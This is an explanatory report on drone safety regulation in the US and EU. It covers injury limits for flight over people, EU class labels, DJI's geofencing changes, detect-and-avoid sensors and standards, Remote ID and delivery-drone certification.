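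Part 107 originally banned flight over anyone not taking part in the operation, unless they were under cover or in a stationary vehicle. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) replaced that ban with four categories of permitted flight.

Category 1 covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds (249.5 grams), including everything attached to them. Category 2 drones can be heavier, but hitting a person must cause less injury than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules). Category 3 raises the figure to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) but bans flight over open-air gatherings. Outside closed sites where everyone has been warned, a Category 3 drone may pass over people but not linger above them. Drones in these three categories must have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. Category 4 is for drones with an airworthiness certificate,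 the FAA's approval of an aircraft as fit to fly.

A falling 1 kg drone gains 9.8 joules per metre, so it reaches the Category 2 figure of 15 joules after 1.5 metres and the Category 3 figure after 3.5 metres. If drones were rigid objects, a 1 kg model could not fly over anyone at a useful height.

Drones bend, break and glance off when they hit a person, so they transfer only part of their energy. ASSURE, a university research group that the FAA funds, ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations on 16 drones and other objects, using crash-test dummies and then human cadavers. From its data, the FAA calculated that a DJI Phantom 3 hitting a head at one particular angle needs 130 foot-pounds of energy before impact to do as much damage as a rigid object with 11 foot-pounds. A Phantom 3 weighs about 1.2 kg and would gain that much energy in a fall of about 15 metres, ignoring drag. ASSURE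 also found that small changes in how the drone strikes cause large changes in the energy transferred, so other angles can be much worse.

Fifteen metres is still low for a drone that may fly at 120, so designers add equipment to limit the harm from a fall. A parachute limits the speed. A rigid 1 kg drone must land at no more than 5.5 metres per second to stay under 15 joules, which takes a canopy somewhat under a metre wide. The canopy area has to grow with the square of the drone's mass, according to the same equation that underlies the 250-gram limit. A 4 kg drone therefore needs 16 times the canopy area of a 1 kg drone, so a light airframe helps a lot. Parachutes also need height to open and do little for a drone hovering five metres up. A frame that snaps or crumples helps at any height because breaking it absorbs energy that would otherwise go into a person's skull.

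Propeller shrouds let a drone comply with the ban on blades that can cut skin. The FAA's original proposal did not include this ban for Category 1, but the agency added it after two airline pilots' organisations objected. A 249-gram Mini is only half a gram under the Category 1 weight limit, so adding guards to meet the blade rule puts it over, and it must then qualify under Category 2 with an injury test.

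Before the 2021 rule, the FAA had been granting more waivers for flight over people, partly because drone parachutes and their documentation had improved, according to Rupprecht Law, a firm that advises drone operators. The rule let manufacturers get that permission once for a whole model. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance for Small Unmanned (sUA) Aircraft* (2025), which took effect that October, approved parachute maker AVSS's own method of proving compliance. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Category 3 Operations* approved one from Wingtra, a Swiss maker of survey drones.

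The industry objected mainly that the 11 and 25 foot-pound figures come from safety standards for debris at missile ranges and space launches. ASSURE itself called them "overly conservative" and wanted the head-injury measures that carmakers use. The FAA replied that its limit applies to the injury, so manufacturers may use the carmakers' measures to show that they meet it. ASTM, an industry standards body, offers four methods in its *Standard Test Method for Assessing the Safety of Small Unmanned Aircraft Impacts* (2021), ranging from a calculation of impact energy to full tests with dummies.

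The FAA's answer is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the cost of the tests. A group representing news organisations warned that manufacturers would be slow to release compliant models. The group seems to have been at least partly right, since many of the Part 107 waivers that police and fire departments now receive still cover flight over people.

The categories are also inconsistent. The task force calculated that a falling 250-gram drone carries about 59 foot-pounds of energy, more than five times the Category 2 figure, yet the drone needs no injury test. It is probably flexible enough to pass one. The FAA kept the weight limit because owners can weigh a drone without specialised equipment.

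### European class labels

The EU wrote its limits into product law, so a manufacturer must prove a drone is safe before selling it, as with a toy or an electric drill. EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2017) compared three options, which were to rely mostly on the pilot, to rely mostly on technical requirements, or to balance the two. EASA proposed a combination. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) turned the technical requirements into class labels. A drone's label determines how close to people it may fly in the open category.

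| Class | Mass limit, including payload | Main design requirements | Where it may fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | No faster than 19 m/s in level flight | Over uninvolved people, but not crowds |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 J transmitted to a head | No faster than 19 m/s; geo-awareness | Near people, without planning to fly over them |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | Low-speed mode of 3 m/s; geo-awareness | 30 m from uninvolved people, or 5 m in low-speed mode |
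| C3 | Under 25 kg and under 3 m across | Geo-awareness | Away from people and 150 m from built-up areas |
| C4 | Under 25 kg | Almost no automatic control | As for C3 |

Classes C5 and C6 belong to the "specific" category, for riskier flights.

The C1 limit reuses the task force's figure of 80 joules but measures the energy differently. The task force counted all the energy a drone has when it lands. EASA's current *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* counts only the energy that reaches the person's head, and it accepts any drone under 900 grams without a measurement. The 80-joule figure therefore corresponds to 250 grams in the US rule and 900 grams in the European one.

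Class C2 gives manufacturers a strong reason to build a low-speed mode, because pilots who use it may fly 5 metres from bystanders instead of 30. This can allow them to inspect a façade on a busy street without closing the street. The mode limits speed to 3 metres per second, at which a 4 kg drone carries 18 joules, compared with 450 at 15 metres per second. Bystanders also have more time to get out of the way. The mode does not protect them from a falling drone. Fixed-wing drones are exempt from it, presumably because most of them would stall at that speed.

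Drones in classes C1 to C3 also need geo-awareness, the ability to load official maps of restricted zones and warn the pilot when the drone is about to enter one. Certification costs also differ by class. The maker of a C0 or C4 drone can declare on its own responsibility that the drone complies, but for C1 to C3 an independent body has to examine the design or approve the manufacturer's quality system.

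### Limits on automatic control

The class C4 requirements are the clearest example in either jurisdiction of rules that keep automation out of a drone. Under the EASA text, a C4 drone must "not be capable of automatic control modes", except for stabilisation that does not directly affect its path and, if the radio link fails, moving its controls to a fixed position set in advance. This rules out flying a programmed route, holding position by satellite and returning home automatically. On a plain reading, it also rules out automatically steering around an obstacle, because that changes the drone's path.

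The European Commission created class C4 because model aircraft, which hobbyists had flown by hand for decades, had a good safety record. C4 aircraft are exempt from nearly everything required of other classes, including geo-awareness, lights and a method for recovering a lost link. The class probably bars automation because the maker of a 20 kg camera drone could otherwise label it C4 and leave out the required equipment. The bar has little effect on commercial designs, since a company that wants automation can choose C3 and accept the extra requirements. Britain has kept the bar in its own version of the class, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Requirements for a class UK4 Unmanned aircraft system*.

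The open category excludes autonomous drones, which affects commercial designs. EASA justifies the exclusion by the lack of a system for verifying them. Product labels are much better suited to mass or top speed, which a laboratory can measure on one sample, than to software that has to cope with situations nobody has listed. For C0 and C1 drones, the EU allows a "follow-me" mode, in which the drone trails its pilot automatically, but the drone must stay within 50 metres and the pilot must be able to take back control. Within those limits, manufacturers can make the software as capable as they like.

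### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2013 DJI began programming its drones not to enter zones around airports and other sensitive sites, a technique called geofencing, though no law required it. After several close calls near John F. Kennedy Airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to make geofencing compulsory in every drone sold in America, but it stalled. Leswing (2015), writing in *Fortune*, quoted a commentator who thought the industry was acting partly to "hold off on draconian legislation". That may explain why DJI kept improving its geofencing, though it had introduced the system two years before the bill.

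In January 2024 DJI began replacing its own zones with official maps in ten European countries, including Germany, France and the UK. It did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025. There, areas that DJI had blocked its drones from entering became "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the pilot, who can then continue.

DJI (2024) linked the European change to the geo-awareness requirement, which makes manufacturers let users load official zone data. That requirement explains the new maps but not the loss of the barrier. The EU text requires only a warning, but DJI could have enforced the official zones, because the text also allows a function that keeps the drone out of an area, as long as the function doesn't disturb the flight controls and the pilot is told about it.

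No American rule had changed, so DJI gave other reasons. It said that regulators make the operator responsible and that none had mandated geofencing in more than a decade. DJI's zones followed international airport templates that didn't always match the FAA's maps. A pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport and then have to wait while DJI staff reviewed a separate request to unlock the drone. This delay was a serious problem for fire and police crews. DroneXL (2025) reported that DJI had staff reviewing these requests around the clock and denied that cost was a main reason for the change.

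The complaint about delays is a persuasive argument for unlocking the drone automatically once the FAA approves a flight, but it doesn't justify removing the barrier for pilots without approval.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* quotes him as warning of an "enormous impact", particularly among pilots who know little about airspace, and as saying there was substantial evidence that geofencing had improved safety. DJI replied that a year of the new system in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk, but gave no figures. Schulman's view carries some weight because he was criticising his former employer over a system it had run while he worked there.

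DJI also argued that Remote ID, a broadcast that works like a number plate, now makes rule-breakers easier to catch. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* disputes this, citing technical limits and probable low compliance among older drones. C-UAS Hub's *DJI Removes Geofencing Allowing Operators to Enter Restricted Airspace* adds that drones under 0.55 pounds are exempt from Remote ID in the United States. DJI's geofencing had covered the Mini series, so a hobbyist can now fly a 249-gram Mini towards a runway without being blocked by DJI's software or having to broadcast Remote ID.

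DJI's geofencing was never a complete barrier. It relied on an internet connection to learn of temporary restrictions like the one over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, where a DJI Mini hit a Canadian firefighting aircraft on 9 January 2025. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* presents the collision as an example of the danger of drones without geofencing, but DJI did not remove the feature in the United States until four days later.

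### What the limits did for safety

A drone that comes in just under a weight limit may be safer than the one it replaced, depending on how much lighter it is. DJI's Mavic 2 Pro of 2018 weighed 907 grams, and its successor, the Mavic 3 of 2021, weighed 895, just under the 900-gram C1 limit. By the falling-drone formula, that reduces impact energy by under 3%, a negligible gain for people below. Going from the 300-gram Spark to the 249-gram Mini reduces it by about 30%, if the two have similar size and drag. The 250-gram limit therefore made drones somewhat safer for people on the ground, while in the Mavic's case the 900-gram limit mostly changed the drone's regulatory class.

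A weight limit also rewards a lighter drone only if the reduction brings it under the limit, so a manufacturer that cuts a drone from 800 grams to 400 gains nothing under the registration rule. The American injury limit is better targeted because it rewards a softer frame or a better parachute at any weight. However, it requires expensive tests, while the cruder weight limit changed one of the world's best-selling drones within four years.

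None of these thresholds accounted for collisions with aircraft. The task force left them out of its calculation for lack of data, and its members from crewed aviation objected at the time. EASA's *Guidance on the design of drones* (2023) reports that, for consumer drones, the damage to an aircraft depends mainly on impact energy, which is determined by the drone's mass and the closing speed. At a closing speed of 100 knots, a 249-gram drone carries about 330 joules, four times the energy used to set the 250-gram limit. The Mini that hit the firefighting aircraft seriously damaged it. EASA's study produced four draft design criteria to make drones less destructive in such collisions, but they would need more work before becoming a standard for the open category.

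## Detect-and-avoid systems and their standards, 2016 to 2026

Weight and injury limits protect people on the ground, but they don't keep a drone away from a crop duster or a rescue helicopter. Flights beyond line of sight rely on a detect-and-avoid system for that. The system has to detect an aircraft, track it, predict its path, decide whether the drone must move, and steer the drone away if necessary. The FAA lets waiver applicants propose their own equipment for each step. Most have chosen a small radio receiver, which determines the aircraft their drones can detect.

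### Finding the aircraft

An ADS-B In receiver adds little weight, and one drone company told GAO that it has a range of a few miles. Each broadcast includes the aircraft's speed, which helps the operator choose which way to move. The receiver misses aircraft that don't broadcast and, at the heights where drones fly, those behind hills. The positions it receives also include any error in the sender's satellite position, and jamming or faking satellite signals can cause such errors over a wide area. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), collision-avoidance computers on crewed aircraft check an ADS-B position by querying the other aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies automatically. A drone with only a receiver can't send that query.

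Cameras can detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Several cameras aimed at different angles can cover the sky all around the drone, while cameras on ground tripods add no weight to it. Software searches the images for small moving objects, but clouds can hide an aircraft and birds can look like one. Ordinary cameras also fail at night, at dusk and in fog, which *Cooperative Sense and Avoid for UAVs using Secondary Radar* (2023) gives as a reason to use a radio-based system. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) instead relies on cameras alone, partly because other sensors are hard to fit on small drones.

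Microphones pick up engine and propeller noise, day or night. Software compares the sound with a library of recordings to identify the type of aircraft, and estimates the direction it comes from. Microphones work best in quiet, remote places, and they cannot detect a glider because it has no engine. One drone company told GAO that adding microphones makes a drone bigger and heavier.

Ground radar sends out a radio signal and detects the reflection. It works day and night and adds no weight to the drone, but it covers one area and is hard to move. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range with the same antenna takes sixteen times the transmitted power. Researchers have also flown small radars on drones, though a lighter radar with a smaller antenna has a shorter range.

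### From a detection to a manoeuvre

A single detection gives a position, so the software has to link several into a track to estimate an aircraft's speed and direction. With two sensors, it must also determine when both have detected the same aircraft. ACAS X, the FAA's newer family of collision-avoidance programs, matches tracks by the aircraft's broadcast identity if there is one and otherwise by how close together the positions are. It then uses the best available source for each aircraft.

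The simplest way to predict an aircraft's path is to extend its track in a straight line, but the prediction can be wrong because sensors make errors and pilots turn. ACAS X therefore uses a range of likely positions instead of a single estimate, so an imprecise track from a camera and a precise one from a broadcast can lead to different decisions.

The version for drones of up to 55 pounds is ACAS sXu. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it with the FAA, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, according to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. Engineers use simulation and optimisation in advance to calculate a penalty for every available action in a very large number of situations, and store the results in tables. In flight, the program looks up the drone's situation and recommends the action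 with the lowest penalty. A near collision carries a large penalty and an unnecessary alert a small one, which is meant to keep the program from sending a drone off its route for every distant aeroplane. RTCA, which writes aviation equipment standards, published one for ACAS sXu in December 2022. More than three years later, FAA officials told GAO that adapting the technology for drone flights beyond line of sight was still in its early stages.

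Whichever sensor detects the other aircraft, either a person or software can steer the drone away. Operators who watch an ADS-B display or a ground radar screen usually do this themselves.

### How much room a drone needs

Pilots judge by eye whether they are "well clear" of other aircraft, but detect-and-avoid software needs a numerical limit. *Safe separation defined*, from AOPA, the association of American private pilots, describes how a US government research panel set one for small drones. The researchers gathered records of low-level flying, including GPS logs from crop dusters, which often fly below radar coverage. They combined these with data on drone flights and simulated millions of crossings. They settled on 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. A drone stops being well clear only when it is within both distances of a crewed aircraft, so it can pass 300 feet directly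 below one.

A worked example shows how far away a drone must detect an aircraft. An aeroplane at 120 knots heads straight for a hovering drone at the same height. The drone needs 10 seconds to react and then flies sideways at 40 knots. In those 10 seconds the aeroplane covers about 2,025 feet. After that, it approaches three times as fast as the drone moves away from its path. The drone would need about 30 seconds to fly 2,000 feet sideways, and a first estimate might simply add the distance the aeroplane covers in that time. That gives about 8,025 feet, which is slightly too short, because the two are closest while the aeroplane is still about 630 feet short of the drone's starting point. The correct distance is

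D = Vt + R√(1 + (V/v)²)

where V is the aeroplane's speed, t the reaction time, R the required clearance and v the drone's speed. The first term is 2,025 feet and the second is 6,325, so the drone must detect the aeroplane about 8,350 feet away, or 1.4 nautical miles. The whole encounter takes about 40 seconds.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which design choices matter most.

| Change to the example | Detection distance needed |
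|---|---|
| None | 8,350 ft (1.4 nautical miles) |
| The drone reacts in 2 seconds | 6,730 ft (1.1) |
| The drone descends 250 feet at 5 metres per second instead of flying sideways | 7,110 ft (1.2) |
| The drone flies sideways at 80 knots | 5,630 ft (0.9) |
| The required clearance is 1,000 feet | 5,190 ft (0.9) |
| The aircraft flies at 60 knots, like many ultralights | 4,620 ft (0.8) |

Replacing a slow human response with fast software saves about 1,600 feet, but a faster drone saves more. Descending also helps, but a drone flying at 200 feet cannot descend 250 feet.

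An ADS-B receiver with a range of a few miles has plenty of margin at 8,350 feet. So does a ground observer in good weather. Tests by the drone company PrecisionHawk found that an observer could reliably spot an aircraft flying at 500 feet from about 2.5 nautical miles away. A camera has much less margin. If it spreads 4,000 pixels across 90 degrees, the body of a light aeroplane coming head-on covers little more than one pixel at 8,350 feet, and the wings form a thin line about eleven pixels long. Cameras with a narrower view give a larger image, but the drone needs more of them.

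To detect an aeroplane by the time it is 8,350 feet away, the drone's microphones must pick up noise that the engine made about nine seconds earlier, when it was about 10,200 feet away, because the aeroplane keeps moving while the sound travels. A ground radar needs an even longer range when the drone is far from it. If the drone is two miles from the radar and the aeroplane is approaching from beyond the drone, the radar needs a range of about three and a half miles.

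The 2,000-foot clearance therefore determines how good a sensor a company must buy, but the research behind it had gaps. According to ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, an FAA-funded project, the clearance distances were often based on simulations in which the drone took no avoiding action, and nobody had checked the distances as a whole against the limits of sensors, the needs of remote pilots or the reactions of other pilots. The software company Unifly (2026), which took part, said in January that the project's tests supported the existing distances when sensors and communications were good enough. The tests also explored shorter horizontal distances under specific conditions. In the worked example, each 100-foot cut in the clearance would reduce the required detection distance by about 316 feet, so a modest cut could allow many more cameras to meet the requirement.

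### Counting simulated near misses

Because collisions are too rare to measure safety directly, engineers simulate large numbers of encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, trace this definition to work on collision warnings for crewed aircraft in the early 1980s. Aircraft size was a main consideration in choosing these distances, and rounding played a small part. Researchers have generally assumed that crewed aircraft have at least ten near mid-air collisions for every actual collision.

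The risk ratio compares two runs of the same encounters, one in which the drone holds its course and one in which the avoidance system is switched on, with its sensor errors and reaction delay. If 1,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system and 300 do with it, the ratio is 0.30. The avoidance manoeuvre itself may have caused some of those 300, and a careful analysis counts these separately, since a system that often causes near-collisions has a different fault from one that reacts too late.

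The simulated encounters come from statistical models of how aircraft fly. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes one built from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The simulation includes more close passes than occur in reality, so that the rare dangerous cases appear often enough to study, and then weights the results to correct for the excess.

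The main detect-and-avoid standard for small drones is F3442, from the industry standards body ASTM. The current edition, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots in lower-risk airspace. It is performance-based, setting maximum risk ratios and leaving the choice of sensors and software open. For encounters with crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, the ratio may not exceed 0.30 for near mid-air collisions or 0.50 for losing well clear. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) describes how to use flight tests to check the sensor models, then calculate the ratios in a fast simulation.

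In *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023), Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues at Boeing tested ACAS sXu by simulating four aircraft crossing a circle about 20 kilometres wide, all at 500 feet, in 122,416 combinations of routes. At least two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in 78.5% of the combinations without avoidance and in 4.1% with ACAS sXu, a ratio of 0.052. The ratio rose to 0.253 when the researchers also imposed a fixed order of priority among the aircraft, apparently because that order conflicted with ACAS sXu's own rules for which aircraft gives way. Both ratios are well below the limit of 0.4 that the team took from F3442.

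These results are encouraging but don't show that a drone with ACAS sXu meets the standard. All four aircraft ran the program and moved out of each other's way, whereas F3442 assumes that only the drone does. The simulated aircraft also couldn't climb or descend, which probably made the results worse.

The standards test the manoeuvre that avoids the other aircraft but not the return to the route, which the study also measured. Without coordination, the simulated aircraft sometimes repeatedly turned back into conflict. With ACAS sXu, they burned 20.7% more fuel on average than on their direct routes, and in 0.16% of the combinations at least one aircraft had still not arrived after 1,000 seconds. For a battery-powered drone, that could mean an emergency landing. Few places have traffic that dense today, but a busy delivery area might.

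Whether 0.30 is strict enough depends on how well pilots avoid other aircraft. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, simulated two pilots who could each see and avoid the other, and who started to turn 10 seconds after spotting the other aircraft. Their ratio was between 0.004 and 0.24, depending on visibility and attentiveness, which is below the 0.30 that F3442 allows a drone.

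The FAA-funded team still concluded that the drone limit was safe enough, because a small drone is harder to hit. About 2.5% of near mid-air collisions between two crewed aircraft would become real collisions, compared with 0.06% to 0.1% when one aircraft is a small drone. Out of 100,000 encounters that would otherwise be near mid-air collisions, a drone that just passes F3442 would therefore collide 18 to 30 times, while two crewed aircraft would collide 10 to 600 times. The best simulated pilots still did better than the drone, but the researchers thought the simulation overstated the pilots' performance, because it gave them the other aircraft's exact position and speed once they saw it.

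Flight tests support that suspicion. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) drew on flights by 137 pilots at Delta State University in Mississippi. The pilots, who didn't know the purpose of the test, wore eye-tracking glasses while other aircraft approached or passed below them. Less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow part of the sky. A simulation using the measurements gave ratios for the pilots broadly in line with F3442's 0.30 and 0.50. If real pilots do manage only about 0.30, the earlier study's arithmetic gives 750 collisions for a pair of pilots and at most 30 for the drone.

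This comparison covers only what happens once an encounter begins, so if drone flights grow tenfold and the ratio stays at 0.30, expected collisions also grow roughly tenfold. F3442 partly addresses this by assuming that a drone meets small crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. ASSURE warned that its simulations might need updating as drone traffic grows. ASTM is now reconsidering the ratios in light of both studies, according to its *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). The revision is also meant to define the size of a shielded area and to cover one pilot flying several drones.

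### One sensor or two

F3442 requires a drone to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but most American drones that fly beyond line of sight don't have to meet it. GAO reported in February 2026 that most of the FAA's waivers rely on ADS-B In receivers. A drone with only such a receiver misses gliders, balloons and military aircraft that don't broadcast, and any aircraft with a failed transmitter. It may also miss crop dusters and helicopters that work entirely outside the airspace where the FAA requires broadcasts.

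Groups representing private pilots, helicopter operators and crop dusters want drones to carry a sensor in addition to ADS-B, an arrangement GAO's interviewees called "ADS-B Plus". The groups wrote to the FAA in 2023 that every drone should be able to detect other aircraft, whether or not those aircraft broadcast their position. FAA officials saw another benefit in a camera or microphone, which would still work if someone jammed satellite signals. Department of Transportation officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to detect and avoid other aircraft.

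The extra weight of a sensor makes a collision worse, which is drone makers' main objection, but this is a weak argument against a sensor that works. Adding 1 kg to a 10 kg drone adds 10% to the impact energy at a given closing speed. If the sensor prevented even a fifth of the remaining collisions, total harm would probably fall. The objection is stronger for very light drones, on which a sensor could be a large share of the weight, and for sensors that miss most of what they are meant to detect.

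The cost argument is more convincing. Matternet's M2 delivery drone, which flies for UPS and others, uses a light ADS-B receiver to detect other aircraft. Alex Norman, the company's head of flight operations, told Aerospace America in August 2025 that adding a camera or radar would require a major redesign, which could cost too much. The M2 was the first non-military drone to receive an FAA type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design. The certificate probably adds to the cost, since a manufacturer can't freely change a certified design. Other companies want no sensor at all. Titan, a security company that flies below 50 feet under a waiver, said it could operate cheaply because it had no detect-and-avoid system.

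Cost and weight gave companies a reason to leave out the second sensor, and the FAA's approvals allowed them to. From 2020, an ASTM standard called for detecting non-broadcasting aircraft, but several operators won broad FAA approval without following it. Their approaches "diverge substantially" from the standard, according to ASTM's *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements* (2025), which proposes a separate standard for systems that detect only aircraft that broadcast. The proposal notes that these operators have met all the FAA's safety requirements since their approval, and it limits the approach to airspace where aircraft broadcast. ASTM is now proposing a standard for the kind of design the FAA had already accepted.

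Another solution is to make more crewed aircraft visible to drones, which would cost drone makers nothing. In 2024 the FAA tested portable ADS-B transmitters that a pilot could carry into an aircraft without an electrical system. The device's position, its orientation and the aircraft's construction could each weaken the signal, and these losses multiplied when they occurred together. The devices would also need approval from the Federal Communications Commission. Some pilots don't want one because they fear the authorities would use the data to enforce noise rules. The FAA's 2025 proposal would give pilots a reason to carry one by tying their right of way over drones to it.

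### What a drone may broadcast

A drone can't solve the problem by announcing itself to crewed aircraft, because section 107.53 of Part 107 bans drones from transmitting ADS-B Out without FAA authorisation. GAO notes that drones flying under the general rules of Part 91 may transmit on a flight plan if the operator stays in two-way contact with air traffic control. This exception suits a large drone on a long flight much better than a delivery drone at 200 feet.

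The FAA bans drones from broadcasting ADS-B because a huge number of transmitters would saturate the frequencies, including for the ground receivers that controllers rely on. That is a good reason to stop a million drones from broadcasting at full power, but the ban also keeps drones off a helicopter pilot's ADS-B display. Two drones cannot use ADS-B to find each other either, so their designers need some other radio link for that. FAA officials told GAO that they had no long-term plan for direct links between aircraft and that industry should determine what it needs.

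Drones do broadcast one signal, Remote ID, which the FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021) describes as a direct radio transmission from the drone, likely over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It sends the drone's identity and position. The FAA had first proposed that drones also send this data over the internet, where people far away could see it, but dropped that requirement from the final rule. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) required drone operators to comply from September 2023.

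The FAA dropped the network requirement, citing security, privacy, poor connectivity and regulatory difficulties (Reichmann, 2021, *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules*). Drone companies that had advised the agency on how such a network would work had also found several problems with it. The airport executives' association, AAAE, reported in *FAA Releases Long-Awaited UAS Remote ID Final Rule* that some airport managers feared the cost of an internet connection would discourage operators from complying. Connectivity is a persuasive reason because a drone inspecting a remote pipeline may have no mobile signal. A rule that required one would have grounded the drone or forced its owner to buy a satellite link.

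Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opposed the FAA's exclusion of network Remote ID. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, also objected, saying the FAA had "missed the opportunity" to allow both network and broadcast methods (AIAA, *FAA UAS Rules Excludes Network Remote ID*, 2021). Delivery companies had an interest in the network method because their drones connect to an operations centre anyway, while a smaller competitor's might not.

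Remote ID's local broadcast keeps the equipment simple, but designers can't rely on it for avoiding collisions. GAO interviewed a researcher who had studied whether crewed aircraft could use Remote ID to avoid drones. The study found that one beacon could reach far enough, but another that also met FAA standards reached only a fraction of that distance. Drone companies had told GAO for a 2024 report that advanced flights need live, networked data on other drones' locations, which a local broadcast doesn't provide. The FAA had no plans to work on this at the time, but it agreed to GAO's recommendation to find a way and was taking steps by June 2025.

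The rule allows companies to share positions online, and delivery companies around Dallas already share flight plans through drone traffic management services, in a trial that the FAA runs with NASA and industry. But other drones may not take part, so a company's drone still needs a way to avoid them. Mosaic ATM's *Demonstration and Validation of RID DAA* reports on an FAA-funded prototype that uses Remote ID broadcasts to keep small drones apart. It excludes encounters with crewed aircraft. The 2025 edition of F3442 defines a way to measure the risk of collisions between drones but does not yet set a limit.

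## Delivery fleets and how many drones one person may supervise, 2019 to 2026

The FAA can waive its line-of-sight rule for a company that inspects power lines, but section 107.205, which lists the provisions the agency may waive, doesn't allow that waiver for carrying other people's goods for payment. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for Zipline, an American drone delivery company, allows flight beyond line of sight under Part 107, but Zipline can't use it to deliver customers' orders for payment. To make those deliveries, it needs the kind of certificate a small charter airline holds.

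Two of the best-known delivery drones are also too heavy for Part 107. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026), Amazon's MK30 weighs 83 pounds fully loaded, and Zipline's newer P2 weighs 55 pounds before it picks up a parcel. Their makers needed the airline-style approval anyway, so the 55-pound limit gave them little reason to save weight. The injury limits for flight over people, which encouraged softer frames and parachutes on small drones, also fall under Part 107, so they don't cover the heaviest drones that fly over American homes.

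### What the air-carrier route demands

In April 2019, Wing became the first drone company to get a certificate under Part 135 of the aviation rules, which covers charter airlines and small cargo carriers. Fortune (2019) reported that Wing had to write extensive manuals, set up training and establish a chain of responsibility for safety, and that US citizens must own most of any company that gets the certificate.

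Many of the rules for these airlines make no sense for a drone, such as those requiring a flight manual on board or two sets of controls in an aircraft used for teaching. A drone company therefore also needs an exemption. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) frees UPS's drone subsidiary from parts of 26 sections of the regulations and imposes a long list of conditions in their place.

The aircraft needs approval too. A cargo plane must have an airworthiness certificate, but section 44807 of the transport code, which replaced section 333, lets the FAA exempt a drone if the operator follows set conditions. PaxEx.Aero reported that Amazon got this exemption for an earlier drone, the MK27, while working towards full certification.

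By the June 2025 audit the FAA had issued only six Part 135 certificates to drone delivery companies, though the average wait had dropped from two and a half years to between six and eight months, as McNabb reported. Later applicants could save work through a summary grant, in which the FAA extends one company's approval to another with a similar enough design and business.

### Proving a drone by flying it

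Matternet took the other option and got the FAA to certify the design of its M2 in 2022. An airliner's manufacturer has to analyse how each important part could fail and how likely that is. Small drones use consumer-grade parts that rarely come with the data for this analysis, so the FAA let Matternet show durability and reliability mainly by flying the whole aircraft many times.

The FAA's criteria for the M2 tie the required reliability to the density of the population the drone will fly over, rather than setting a fixed number of test hours. The drone must complete the tests without any failure that causes a crash, a loss of control, an escape from its permitted area or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. Once a test aircraft has started, every flight it makes counts, so the manufacturer can't leave out the bad ones. The flights must cover wind, temperature, night flying,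 heavy loads and the number of drones each pilot will supervise.

The longer a test runs without a failure, the stronger the evidence that failures are rare. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls below 5% when λ is more than about 3/T, so T hours without a failure are good evidence that the rate is lower than about 3/T. For example, 3,000 hours without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would log those hours in 38 days, but they would need about ten years to show a rate of less than one failure per 100,000 hours.

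The MK30 flies under an exemption, and its test campaign ended with 360 hours of FAA certification flights, according to Amazon. Even without a failure, 360 hours could only rule out a failure rate above one per 120 hours. FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* reported that FAA inspectors also watched flight demonstrations and studied the design and test data. To test the avoidance system, Amazon flew real aeroplanes and helicopters at the drone from many angles.

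Flight hours also apply only to the version of the drone that flew them. Matternet needed FAA approval to add software that lets pilots work from a distant control room, and the FAA took from 1 to 28 October 2021 to approve the change. That is quick for aviation but slow for a software company. In slides for regulators, Zipline (2026) asked them not to reset approvals for every new deployment.

### A pilot with four commands

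The pilot of a delivery drone such as UPS's M2 has little control over it. Planners choose the route in advance, and the crew can't change it. The drone flies itself within a programmed boundary and carries a second satellite navigation unit in case the first fails. If it exceeds safe flight limits or crosses the boundary, it automatically releases a parachute, and the parachute system has its own battery. If it loses contact for longer than a set time because its main flight computer has failed, it flies to the nearest landing spot that planners marked along the route.

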